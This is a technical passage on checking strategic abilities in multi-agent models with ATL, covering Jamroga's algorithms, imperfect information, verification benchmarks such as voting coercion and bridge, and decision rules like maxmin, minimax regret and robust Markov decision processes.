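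For a robber who can see the code, the search for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open starts with *open*. The first round adds *zero*, with the choice "enter 0", and *one*, with the choice "enter 1". The second round adds *start*, because the guard can only move the game to *zero* or *one*. No round adds *locked*. The recorded choices form the plan. The plan can't loop, because each choice leads to states added in an earlier round.

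### The rocket example

Jamroga tests his version on a modified planning puzzle in which a cargo has to reach Paris. A rocket flies between London and Paris and needs refueling after every flight. Agent *x* can load the cargo, unload it or move the rocket. Agent *y* can unload or move, and *z* can load or refuel. All three act at once, and each may also do nothing. A flight takes priority over loading and unloading. Otherwise, the cargo goes into the rocket if more agents load than unload, comes out if more unload than load, and stays where it is if the numbers are equal.

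The cargo can be in London, in the rocket or in Paris, and the rocket can be in either city with or without fuel, which makes 12 states. In four of them the cargo is already in Paris. For each of the other eight, the table shows the round in which the state joins the growing set and the choice that goes with it. The choices are those in Jamroga's plans, and the rounds follow from the rules.

| Cargo | Rocket | *x* and *y* together | *x* and *z* together |
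|---|---|---|---|
| in rocket | Paris, no fuel | 1: both unload | 1: *x* unloads |
| in rocket | Paris, fuel | 1: both unload | 4: *x* unloads |
| in rocket | London, fuel | 2: *x* moves | 2: *x* moves |
| in rocket | London, no fuel | never | 3: *x* loads, *z* refuels |
| London | London, no fuel | never | 4: both load |
| London | London, fuel | 3: *x* loads | 7: both load |
| London | Paris, fuel | never | 5: *x* moves |
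| London | Paris, no fuel | never | 6: *z* refuels |

Agents *x* and *y* can deliver the cargo from London if the rocket is there with fuel, but otherwise they depend on *z*, who may refuse to refuel it. Agents *x* and *z* have an infallible plan from every state. When the cargo is already in the rocket in London and *z* refuels, *x* still "loads", to cancel *y*'s vote in case *y* tries to unload. The seventh round covers the case where *y* instead interferes by flying the empty rocket to Paris. The others must then refuel it, bring it back, load it, refuel it again, fly to Paris and unload. On its own, *x* can guarantee delivery only if the cargo is already in Paris, because *z* can cancel every attempt to unload.

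The shrinking version checks the opposite, whether *z* alone can keep the cargo out of Paris forever. It starts with the eight states in the table. The first round removes the two states where the loaded rocket is in Paris, since *x* and *y* can outvote *z* there. The second removes the state where the loaded rocket is in London with fuel, because *x* can fly it to Paris. The third removes the state where a fuelled rocket is next to the cargo in London. In the four remaining states, *z* can keep the cargo out of Paris just by refusing to refuel the rocket.

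These are exactly the four states from which *x* and *y* have no plan, but the two sets of states do not always coincide. In matching pennies, for example, if both players choose at the same time, neither has a plan that is certain to win. A's inability to guarantee φ does not mean that the other agents can prevent it, so the algorithm returns no plan for a formula such as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ.

An agent also can't always combine two plans. For example, it may be able to stay in its initial state forever or to halt the system, but it can't do both. Jamroga gives a similar warning about the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win. An agent can satisfy it by always keeping a way to win open, even if winning once would rule out ever winning again.

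The running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

### Minimax search as a special case

Game programs often choose moves by minimax search. The program builds a tree of possible moves, gives each final position a payoff, and works back from the end, taking the highest payoff on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Jamroga shows that his algorithm can do the same. The modeller labels each final position with its payoff, checks for each payoff whether the player can force a position with that label, and takes the highest payoff the player can force.

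In games with more than two payoffs, the labels have to mean "at least this much". If the opponent can choose between final positions worth 2 and 3, the player can guarantee at least 2 but not exactly 2.

Standard minimax needs a finite tree in which the players take turns, while the model-checking version also allows simultaneous moves and games that return to earlier states. But ATL strategies don't randomize, so in the three-by-three game from Jamroga's 2003 paper, the algorithm would find a guaranteed payoff of −1, although a mixed strategy guarantees an expected payoff of 0.

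### Why hidden information breaks the method

The algorithm chooses an action separately for each state. For the vault, it chooses "enter 0" in *zero* and "enter 1" in *one*, but a robber who cannot see the code needs a uniform strategy, which uses the same action in both states.

A natural fix is to add a state only if one choice works from every state the agent cannot distinguish from it. This gives the right answer for the vault, because neither *zero* nor *one* joins the set. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2015), in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, tried this method, knowing it was not correct in general. One test was Castles, a game in which workers attack and defend three castles. With three workers, their program took 0.011 seconds to check whether two of them could defeat the third castle. An exact model checker called MCMAS had needed 72 seconds,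 and another, SMC, had not finished within two hours.

But the repaired method can give both false positives and false negatives, as the same researchers proved two years later (the examples here are simpler than theirs). Suppose the robber can't tell an open vault from a locked one. The method starts from the states where the vault is open, so it counts *open* as a success. But a strategy de re would also have to succeed from *locked*, which is impossible. For a single agent, the method avoids such false positives if it starts only from states where the agent knows that the goal is true. For groups, it can still give false positives, because different members may be unable to distinguish different pairs of states.

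False negatives are harder to remove. For example, suppose an agent without memory can enter a left or a right room, and the two look the same from inside. Button A wins in the left room, and button B wins in the right one. The plan "go left, then press A" cannot fail. A backward search never finds this plan, because it has to consider the right room too, even though an agent following the plan never goes there, and no single button wins in both rooms.

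The algorithm therefore has to judge a uniform strategy as a whole. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can distinguish. An agent with three actions in each of 10 such situations has 59,049 memoryless strategies, and with 50 situations it has about 7 × 10²³.

### How hard the problem is

The cost of checking ATL formulas depends on what the agents can see and remember.

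| Strategies allowed | Cost of checking an ATL formula |
|---|---|
| Agents see the whole current state | P-complete, with time proportional to transitions × formula length |
| Uniform, without memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Uniform, with perfect recall | From EXPTIME-complete to undecidable |

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) brings together these results from several papers. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems as often as needed.

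Once someone proposes a uniform memoryless strategy, a program can delete every choice that conflicts with it and quickly check the remaining paths. A formula with several strategic operators may require many searches for strategies, and later searches can depend on the results of earlier ones.

An agent with perfect recall can choose a different action after each of infinitely many histories. For a single agent, a program can track the set of states the agent considers possible, although there may be exponentially many such sets. This method doesn't work for groups whose members see different things. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea showed in 2011 that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every finite model.

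Uncertainty about which model is correct has the same effect as a hidden state. An agent that combines two models of the vault into one structure, as described earlier, can no longer rely on the fast algorithm, even if it always sees the code, the keypad and the door.

All these results measure complexity relative to the full list of states and transitions, which can be huge. In one model of an election, each voter has 15 possible local states, so four voters produce 50,625 combinations and ten would produce about 577 billion. Researchers call this growth the state-space explosion. Even the linear-time algorithm becomes unusable if the model doesn't fit in memory.

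### Lower and upper bounds

When a formula is hard to check, a program can sometimes get the answer by checking two others that are easier to check. Jamroga and colleagues (2017) use one formula that is harder for the agents to satisfy than the original and one that is easier to satisfy. The original is true if the first is true, and false if the second is false.

In the easier formula, the agents have perfect information. If an agent has no plan even when it sees everything, it can't have one when it sees less.

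The check for the harder formula uses a safer version of the backward search. This search starts from the states where every member of the group knows that the goal is true. It then adds states in blocks. Two states are in the same block if a chain of indistinguishable pairs connects them. The search adds a block only if one uniform strategy takes the group from every state in the block into the current set. Because the search fixes the choices for a whole block at once, they cannot conflict later. The group may also take a different number of steps from different states in the block. This helps if, for example, a door opens after one push in one world and after two in another, and the agent cannot tell how often it has pushed.

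If the two answers differ, they do not settle the question. For the vault in *zero* without a display, the upper bound is "yes" and the lower bound is "no", and the correct answer is "no". The bounds also differ for the two similar rooms, but there the correct answer is "yes".

If the formula is only about individual agents, checking both bounds takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. For larger groups, the worst-case complexity is between NP and Δ₂ᴾ.

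### Tools and benchmarks

MCMAS is an open-source model checker that stores sets of states in a compact symbolic form. According to the 2017 paper, it was the only public tool at the time that could check ATL with imperfect information, although its developers had concentrated on strategies with perfect information. The paper compares MCMAS with a simple, unoptimised Python program that computes the two bounds.

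In the voting benchmark, a coercer tries to make sure that a voter either votes for candidate 1 or gets punished. In the bridge benchmark, the declarer plays her own and her partner's cards and has to win more than half of the remaining tricks, whatever cards her opponents hold. The decks are small, and "8 cards" means two for each of the four players.

| Benchmark | States | MCMAS, exact | Both bounds |
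|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 2 voters | 225 | 14.8 s | 0.003 s |
| Voting, 3 voters | 3,375 | over 48 h | 0.17 s |
| Voting, 4 voters | 50,625 | over 48 h | 23.6 s |
| Bridge, 8 cards | 310 | 2.42 h* | 0.003 s |
| Bridge, 12 cards | 12,626 | over 48 h | 0.21 s |
| Bridge, 16 cards | 534,722 | over 48 h | 175 s |
| Bridge, 20 cards* | 2,443,467 | over 48 h | 76.5 h |

The times for the bounds exclude building the model, which took 44 minutes for the largest bridge game. The bridge figures are averages over 20 random deals, except those with an asterisk, which come from a single deal. The bounds agreed in every case in the table. In the 8-card, 12-card and 16-card games, the declarer had an infallible plan in 60 to 70 percent of the deals.

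The speed advantage depends on the question. With four voters, MCMAS took only 0.12 seconds to establish that a voter had no way to avoid both the vote for candidate 1 and the punishment. It did badly when there was a winning strategy to find.

The bounds don't always agree either. When the declarer was absent-minded and did not see the cards until the end of each trick, the bounds agreed in 90 percent of the 8-card deals and 80 percent of the 12-card deals. Jamroga and colleagues also checked some deals by hand and found that the gap grows with decks of more than 20 cards (a full bridge deck has 52).

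They also concluded that the lower bound is not useful for Castles or for Tian Ji, a horse-racing game that had been the other standard benchmark. The states in those models do not record the players' past actions, so players must allow for situations that their own strategy has ruled out, as with the two rooms. The paper argues that such benchmarks are unrealistic, since people rarely forget what they did a few steps ago.

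Members of the same research group develop STV ("StraTegic Verifier"), a tool specifically for strategies under imperfect information. They presented it in 2019 and later added model reductions and goals about knowledge. In 2024, Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone introduced VITAMIN, a modular framework to which developers can add new logics and types of model.

### Searching fewer strategies and smaller models

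An exact search can leave out strategies that cannot be better than others. It builds a strategy piece by piece, through partial strategies that fix the actions in only some situations. Suppose one route to the keypad always gets the robber there, while another leads either there or to a guard. If a plan works with the second route, it also works with the first, so the program can skip the second. Researchers say that the first partial strategy dominates the second.

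This technique greatly reduced the computation needed on some earlier benchmarks but did not help with Selene, a real voting protocol that lets voters check that the system has recorded their votes. After the votes are published, each voter receives a tracker for finding her own vote on a public board. A voter under pressure can obtain a false tracker that points to a vote the coercer wants to see. In *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues (2022) asked whether the coercer has a strategy that lets him know, at the end of the election, whether the voter has voted for a particular candidate. The strategies in their model contained no redundancy, so looking for dominated ones only slowed the program down.

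Other methods handled much larger models than those of 2017. With six agents, the Selene model had 76 million states and 498 million transitions. A depth-first search tries one strategy at a time and backtracks when one fails. When the coercer had a strategy, this search found one in about half a second, while computing the bounds took over 40 seconds. When the coercer had no strategy, the search took more than 5 seconds and computing the bounds took about 2.

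The main obstacle in the study was building the model. With seven agents, the program had not finished building it after 20 hours on a server with 96 processors and 991 gigabytes of memory. Partial order reduction made the six-agent model about 30 percent smaller. It avoids storing both orders of two actions by different agents when the actions do not affect each other.

Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025), in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, avoid building the global model for some questions. They observe that the lower-bound search mostly adds or removes whole sets of states that look the same to the agent. Each set corresponds to one of the agent's local states, so the search can run on the agent's own model, which is exponentially smaller than the global one. The method applies to asynchronous systems, where agents don't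 all move in step. So far it covers only the abilities of individual agents, and only goals whose achievement the agent can observe.

Many systems also contain the same component several times. In *Hierarchical Models of Multi-Agent Systems* (Galimullin, Jamroga and colleagues, 2026), a modeller can describe such a component once, as a module with entrances and exits, and refer to it wherever it occurs. In the paper's voting example, one module represents both online and on-site registration.

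Writing out every copy of a module can make the model exponentially larger. If each of 30 modules contains all the modules below it, the full model contains more than 500 million copies. The new algorithm works on the modules directly, starting with the innermost. For an "until" goal, it labels each entrance by whether the group can reach the goal inside the module, can at least reach an exit with the goal still possible, or can do neither. Whether an exit is good or bad depends on what comes after it, so the algorithm makes a version of the module for each combination of good and bad exits.

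The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For formulas of limited length and modules with a limited number of exits, the running time is proportional to the size of the compact model. The paper reports no experiments and assumes perfect information. The printed procedure appears to test exits one at a time. If so, it would miss plans where the opponents choose which of two exits the group takes and the group can win from either.

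### When the answer is "unknown"

A model checker can also work with more than two truth values. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) describes several situations that call for this. When a program monitors a running reactor, the value of "the reactor will eventually cool down" is unknown until the reactor cools, and then it becomes true. A statement's value can also be unknown when a checker examines only the first *n* steps of each path. Databases that contradict each other may call for another value, "inconsistent".

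Unknown answers also arise when a modeller simplifies a large model by merging states. The standard technique, may/must abstraction, checks the merged model twice. In the cautious check, the group keeps only the options it has in all the merged states, while its opponents keep every option they have in any of them. The generous check does the reverse. If the group has a plan under the cautious check, it also has one in the original model. If it has no plan under the generous check, it has none in the original. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

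Suppose a bank merges honest and dishonest customers into one state and wants to earn at least 0.5 in every round. In the cautious check, the customer may cheat, so no offer guarantees 0.5. In the generous check, the customer can only do what both kinds can do, which is accept or skip, and the safe offer earns 0.5 either way. Because the two checks give different results, the bank can't tell from the merged model whether it has a safe plan, and it has to split the state again.

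Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues extend ATL* to any number of truth values, even if the values don't form a single order from worst to best. For example, the statement "the area is polluted" could have the values "highly", "much", "little" and "not at all". When the values do form a single order, a strategic formula takes the highest value that the group can guarantee, as with a maxmin strategy. The method translates checks with several values into ordinary yes-or-no checks, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of values.

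Three-valued methods can help even when agents have perfect recall, a case for which no complete algorithm exists. Researchers have built a checker that limits how much the agents remember and returns "unknown" when this limit prevents a definite answer.

### What a positive answer proves

If the model checker is correct, a positive answer proves that a strategy exists in the formal model for agents with the memory and information the modeller gave them. If the tool also returns the strategy, another program can check it, which is much easier than finding it.

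Checking the Selene model doesn't prove that the deployed system is safe. The model leaves out the protocol's cryptography and covers only the interaction between voters, coercer and election authority, so the check would not detect an attack on the encryption.

The formula can also be wrong. In the 2017 voting benchmark, voters could wait in any state, so a voter could wait forever and never vote. The researchers had to rewrite their formulas to exclude such cases. Under the original formulas, the coercer would have failed simply because the voter never finished, and that would not have shown that she was safe from coercion.

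A negative answer rules out only the kind of infallible plan the checker looked for, so an agent with a better memory might still have one. If there is no infallible plan, the ATL planning algorithm returns nothing, even though the agent still has to do something. Jamroga counts this among the most serious drawbacks of planning with ATL.

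## Rules for choosing a plan when the models disagree

When an agent has no infallible plan, or only one with a very low payoff, it needs a rule for ranking plans by their payoffs under each of its models. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can lead to different choices even when the payoffs are the same.

Much of this work builds on the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald began to develop in the early 1940s. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), the economist Trygve Haavelmo was struggling in the same years with the related problem of what it means for decision-making that models can at most approximate reality.

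Jamroga also simulated a milder version of the bank game, in which an honest customer brings in the same amounts as before but a cheat costs the bank less. Suppose the agent in this game must make a single offer and has two models, "always accepts" and "always cheats". Neither model predicts a skipped offer. The last three columns of the table give the figures that three of the rules compare.

| Offer | Always accepts | Always cheats | Average, with 70% on "always accepts" | Worst case | Largest regret |
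|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30 | −30 | 12 | −30 | 30 |
| Normal | 10 | −9 | 4.3 | −9 | 20 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 29.5 |

### Averages and worst cases

Write *u*(*a*, *m*) for the expected payoff of plan *a* if model *m* is right. A Bayesian agent has a prior, which gives each model *m* a probability *P*(*m*) before any further evidence arrives. It chooses the plan with the highest average

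E_P(*a*) = Σₘ *P*(*m*) · *u*(*a*, *m*).

If the "always accepts" model has a probability of 70%, the risky offer averages 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 and is clearly the best. It remains the best as long as that probability is above about 51.2%. The safe offer is the best below about 48.6%, so the normal offer is the best only in the narrow range between them. The range is narrow because a bank that makes the risky offer 32% of the time and the safe offer otherwise does almost as well as one that makes normal offers. This mixture earns about 10 from an honest customer and loses about 9.7 to a cheat.

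A maxmin agent applies the rule described earlier, with models in place of the opponent's moves. It chooses the safe offer, the plan with the highest value of minₘ *u*(*a*, *m*).

Both rules are special cases of one that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived from axioms. The agent has a set *C* of probability distributions, computes the average under each, and judges every plan by the lowest result:

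V(*a*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_P(*a*).

If *C* contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If *C* contains every distribution over the models, the agent judges each offer by its worst model and makes the safe offer. Sets between these extremes can lead the agent to take a risk. For example, if it is sure only that "always accepts" has a probability between 60% and 80%, the three offers have worst-case averages of 6, 2.4 and 0.3, so it makes the risky offer.

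Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red in urn B would both need a probability below one half. A set of distributions can fit them, for example one in which the share of black balls in urn B ranges from 40% to 60%. Either bet on urn B then has a worst-case expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

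The standard axiom of independence rules out such preferences. It requires that an agent's ranking of two plans stay the same if the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third plan. Suppose a person who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in urn B tosses a fair coin to pick the colour. The coin toss is a hedge, because it makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The person therefore prefers it to simply betting on red. This violates independence, which requires mixing black with red to be no better than mixing red with itself, and the latter is just a bet on red.

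Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep the axiom only for third plans whose prospects are the same in every state, and call this certainty-independence. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two plans likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The other three axioms are conventional and require that the agent can rank all plans consistently, that its preferences have no sudden jumps, and that it never prefers a plan to another that is at least as good in every state. They prove that preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when the formula above represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set *C*. Unless the agent is indifferent between all plans, its preferences also determine *C* uniquely. The theorem does not specify which distributions an agent ought to include in *C*.

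### Minimax regret

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, is the usual reference for a rule based on missed opportunities. The regret of a plan under a model is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available under that model:

R(*a*, *m*) = max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *m*) − *u*(*a*, *m*).

The agent chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the customer always accepts, the best offer earns 30, so the risky, normal and safe offers have regrets of 0, 20 and 29.5. If the customer always cheats, the best offer earns 0, and the regrets are 30, 9 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 30, 20 and 29.5, so the agent makes the normal offer. The safe offer's largest regret is high because the offer gives up nearly all the profit from an honest customer, which a maxmin agent does not count as a loss.

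An agent that is allowed to randomise can do better still. If it makes the risky offer about 27% of the time and the normal offer otherwise, its expected regret is about 14.6 under either model.

The amount an agent could have earned depends on what else it could have done, so its choice can change when someone adds an option that it would never use. Suppose the bank considers a fourth, "extravagant" offer that earns 45 from an honest customer and loses 80 to a cheat. The best payoff from an honest customer rises to 45, which changes the regrets:

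| Offer | Regret if always accepts | Regret if always cheats | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extravagant | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Risky | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Normal | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Safe | 44.5 | 0 | 44.5 |

The agent now makes the risky offer instead of the normal one, although the extravagant offer is by far the worst under this rule and the other offers haven't changed. Removing an option can matter too. If the bank withdraws the normal offer from the original list, the agent makes the safe offer, because its largest regret is 29.5 and the risky offer's is 30. The other two rules don't have this problem. With the extravagant offer on the list, a maxmin agent still makes the safe offer, and an agent that averages with 70% on "always accepts" still makes the risky one, since the extravagant offer averages only 7.5.

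Choosing which options to list is therefore part of the designer's decision. Someone who wanted the bank to take more risks could make it do so by adding an absurd offer to the list. A defender of the regret rule can answer that the new offer is relevant because it shows that an honest customer is worth 45 to the bank, not 30. That answer is stronger if the bank might really make the offer than if the offer is only a theoretical option.

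### Weighting a trusted distribution against the worst case

An agent may have a distribution it partly trusts, for example from experience with similar customers. Averaging relies on this distribution entirely, while maxmin over all the models ignores it. *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise. The agent considers only plans whose worst case is within a set amount of the best it could guarantee, then picks the one with the best average under the trusted distribution. In the milder game, the bank can guarantee 0. If it accepts a worst case of −9, its best plan is the normal offer, and if it accepts −30, its best plan is the risky offer.

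The name "Hodges-Lehmann rule" now often refers to a weighted form, in which the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

H(*a*) = (1 − ε) · E_P(*a*) + ε · minₘ *u*(*a*, *m*),

where *P* is the trusted distribution and ε is a number from 0 to 1. At ε = 0 the agent averages, and at ε = 1 it uses maxmin. With 70% on "always accepts" and ε = 0.2, the risky offer scores 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 30 = 3.6, the normal offer 1.64 and the safe offer 0.28. The risky offer is the best until ε reaches about 0.27. The normal offer is then the best up to about 0.305, and the safe offer after that.

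If the agent can randomise, the limit and the weight lead to the same plans. For example, a bank that accepts a worst case of −4.5 does best by making the normal offer half the time and the safe offer the other half. In the weighted form, the two offers tie at ε ≈ 0.305, so this mixture is among the best plans at that value.

The weighted rule looks like an ad hoc blend of two principles, but it is also an instance of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Let *C* contain every distribution of the form (1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*, where *Q* can be any distribution over the models. Statisticians call this set an ε-contamination of *P*. The average payoff of a plan *a* under one of its members is

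(1 − ε) · E_P(*a*) + ε · E_Q(*a*).

Only the second term depends on *Q*. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so E_Q(*a*) is never below minₘ *u*(*a*, *m*). It equals that minimum when *Q* puts all its weight on the worst model for *a*. The lowest average over the set is therefore H(*a*).

In the bank example, with *P* at 70% and ε = 0.2, the probability of "always accepts" can be anything from 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 76%. At 56%, the least favourable value, the risky offer averages 0.56 × 30 − 0.44 × 30 = 3.6, which equals its weighted score.

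So an agent that mixes an average with a worst case acts as if its distribution could have an error of up to size ε and it knew nothing about the form of that error. This can be too pessimistic if the agent does know something about the error. For example, if experience shows that at least 65% of new customers are honest, the agent has no reason to allow for 56%. The equivalence also doesn't determine how large ε should be. Jamroga's agent weights a learned model by its confidence in that model and a worst-case model by the remainder, which is the same formula with ε equal to one minus the confidence.

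### The Bayesian objection

Savage also gave the best-known argument for using a single prior. In 1954 he proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two plans have the same result in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that result is. On this view, an agent that doubts its models should put a prior over them and update it as evidence comes in.

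The principle fails in a version of Ellsberg's experiment with a single urn. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. There are four possible bets, and the last column shows each bet's lowest expected payoff if the probability of red can be anything from 0 to ⅔.

| Bet on | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
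| black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person might prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, and also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". The first preference requires black to be more probable than red, and the second requires the opposite. A maxmin agent has both preferences. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many experiments that Ellsberg's urns inspired and describe aversion to ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world.

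In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) grant that these choices have intuitive appeal but argue that their consequences are absurd once an agent receives information between decisions. Suppose the agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins 10 for correctly guessing whether it is black or red. Beforehand, its best plan is to guess red, which gives it the "red or yellow" bet. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every distribution in its set, the probability of black is now between ⅓ and 1, and that of red between 0 and ⅔. Guessing black is now worth at least 3.33, while guessing red may be worth nothing. The agent therefore switches to black, the plan it had ranked lower.

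If the agent does not foresee the switch, it may pay a small fee for the chance to follow its original plan. It then ends up with the "black or yellow" bet minus the fee, even when it could have had that bet for free. If the agent foresees the switch, it prefers not to find out whether the ball is yellow. It values the two plans at 6.67 and 3.33 in advance, so it would pay up to 3.33 to avoid free information. A Bayesian agent in the same position would never pay to stay ignorant, because information cannot lead it to choose something it expected to be worse.

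An agent that can bind itself to its original plan avoids both problems, but it can let sunk costs affect its decisions, which economics students are taught to avoid. Suppose it can pay a fee in advance to raise its prize on yellow from 0 to 10. If the fee is 3, it pays and plans to guess red, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the fee is 4, it keeps its money and plans to guess black, which is worth 3.33. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in what it has already spent, yet it guesses red if it paid the fee and black if it didn't.

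These objections concern maxmin and related models of ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly exclude minimax regret. The objections have less force for an agent that makes only one choice, since it has no earlier plan to abandon. They become pressing when an agent plans over several steps with a set of models.

### Priors that nothing supports

The main defence of the worst-case rules is that a single prior can be arbitrary. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine an official who must decide whether to give newborn babies another vaccine. The vaccine would prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They also imagine a government considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons, when its experts disagree about how likely this is. If war is the best decision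 at a probability of 90% but not at 20%, they argue, it would be irrational to pick 90% and act as if it were known.

Giving every possibility the same probability is still arbitrary, because the result depends on how the modeller lists the possibilities. In the milder bank game, equal weights on the two models make the normal offer the best, with an average of 0.5. If the modeller splits "always cheats" into two models that behave identically, one for professional thieves and one for amateurs, equal weights on the three models reduce the probability of acceptance to one third, and the safe offer becomes the best. The split does not affect maxmin or minimax regret, although minimax regret has a similar weakness, since it depends on the list of options.

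Gilboa and colleagues argue that Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of the axioms and will never change their mind, whatever the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs also need some justification, and that this requirement can conflict with consistency. When it does, an agent can fall back on a default, such as the status quo, or choose the plan with the best worst case (maxmin). They admit that neither is perfectly rational. Maxmin, for example, violates the sure-thing principle, a principle they find very appealing. In some situations, they think no perfectly rational choice exists.

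A Bayesian can reply that an agent that refuses to name a probability still makes a judgement about it. An agent that makes the normal offer in the milder game acts like a Bayesian who gives "always accepts" a probability of about 50%, and one that makes the safe offer acts as if the probability were below 48.6%. If the agent would reject that probability when asked, it is hard to see why it should act on it. The defenders answer that the agent has no such belief, and that the same caution may match a different probability in its next decision. A Bayesian would say that Savage's axioms were meant to exclude this inconsistency.

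In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies more directly to the objection about free information, arguing that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour comes from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, the news about yellow does harm only because it leads the agent to abandon its plan, so hearing it would do no harm if the agent could still commit itself to red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with other kinds of commitment, on the grounds that a smoker who throws away their cigarettes is dealing with a craving they can't reason away, whereas an agent that refuses information is protecting itself from its own way of reasoning, which it could change. This is a good point against an agent that regards its set of distributions as a matter of taste. It is weaker if the agent has a set because the evidence doesn't single out one distribution,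 since changing its reasoning would then mean inventing a prior.

Another response, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of the objections do not apply to more recent models of ambiguity and that Ellsberg's urns are not the best setting for understanding why reasonable people are cautious. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder*, their reply to critics, that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

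Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain the Ellsberg choices in a way that matters for agents with opponents. In everyday life, whoever proposes a bet may have fixed the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. On their account, people mistakenly apply this habit to an urn whose contents nobody can manipulate. Caution is a rational strategic response, in their view, when an opponent can change the odds. A bank's customers can do this because they see the offer before deciding whether to cheat. So the bank's agent may have good reason to be cautious even on the Bayesian account, though it would justify its caution by modelling the customer's incentives, not by an aversion to ambiguity.

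## Planning over many steps for a whole set of models

An agent that judges plans by their worst case can want to abandon its plan halfway, as in the example with the urn of 120 balls. Whether this happens depends on what the agent assumes about its models. If it assumes that the harmful model can change at every step, planning is fairly easy and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan, but its plans are often too cautious. If it assumes that one unknown model stays the same throughout, it can run tests to identify that model, but good plans are much harder to compute.

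### Robust Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process needs an exact probability for every transition. A robust Markov decision process replaces these with an uncertainty set *U*, which contains every transition function the agent considers possible. The agent looks for the strategy π with the highest worst-case total reward:

max over π of min over *P* in *U* of E[ Σₜ γᵗ · *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

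Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

These models have been an active research area since the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) credits much of the basic theory to Garud Iyengar and, independently, to Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The central tool is a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value *V*(*s*) of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

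*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ · min over *P* in *U*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *P*(*s*′) · *V*(*s*′) }.

*U*(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible distributions over the next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. The ordinary equation is the same except that it has a single distribution and no minimum. A program can solve the robust equation by starting with *V* = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

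Suppose the bank's agent trusts its 70/10/20 profile but knows only roughly how likely customers are to return. The probability is 0.1 to 0.3 after a risky offer, 0.7 to 0.85 after a normal one, and 0.85 to 0.95 after a safe one. A lost customer is worth nothing, so the worst case is always the lowest probability of return. Every customer leaves eventually, so the example needs no discounting. The table shows the worst-case value of each offer, assuming the agent chooses the best offer in all later rounds.

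| Rounds left | Risky | Normal | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 12.21 | 11.87 | 9.89 |
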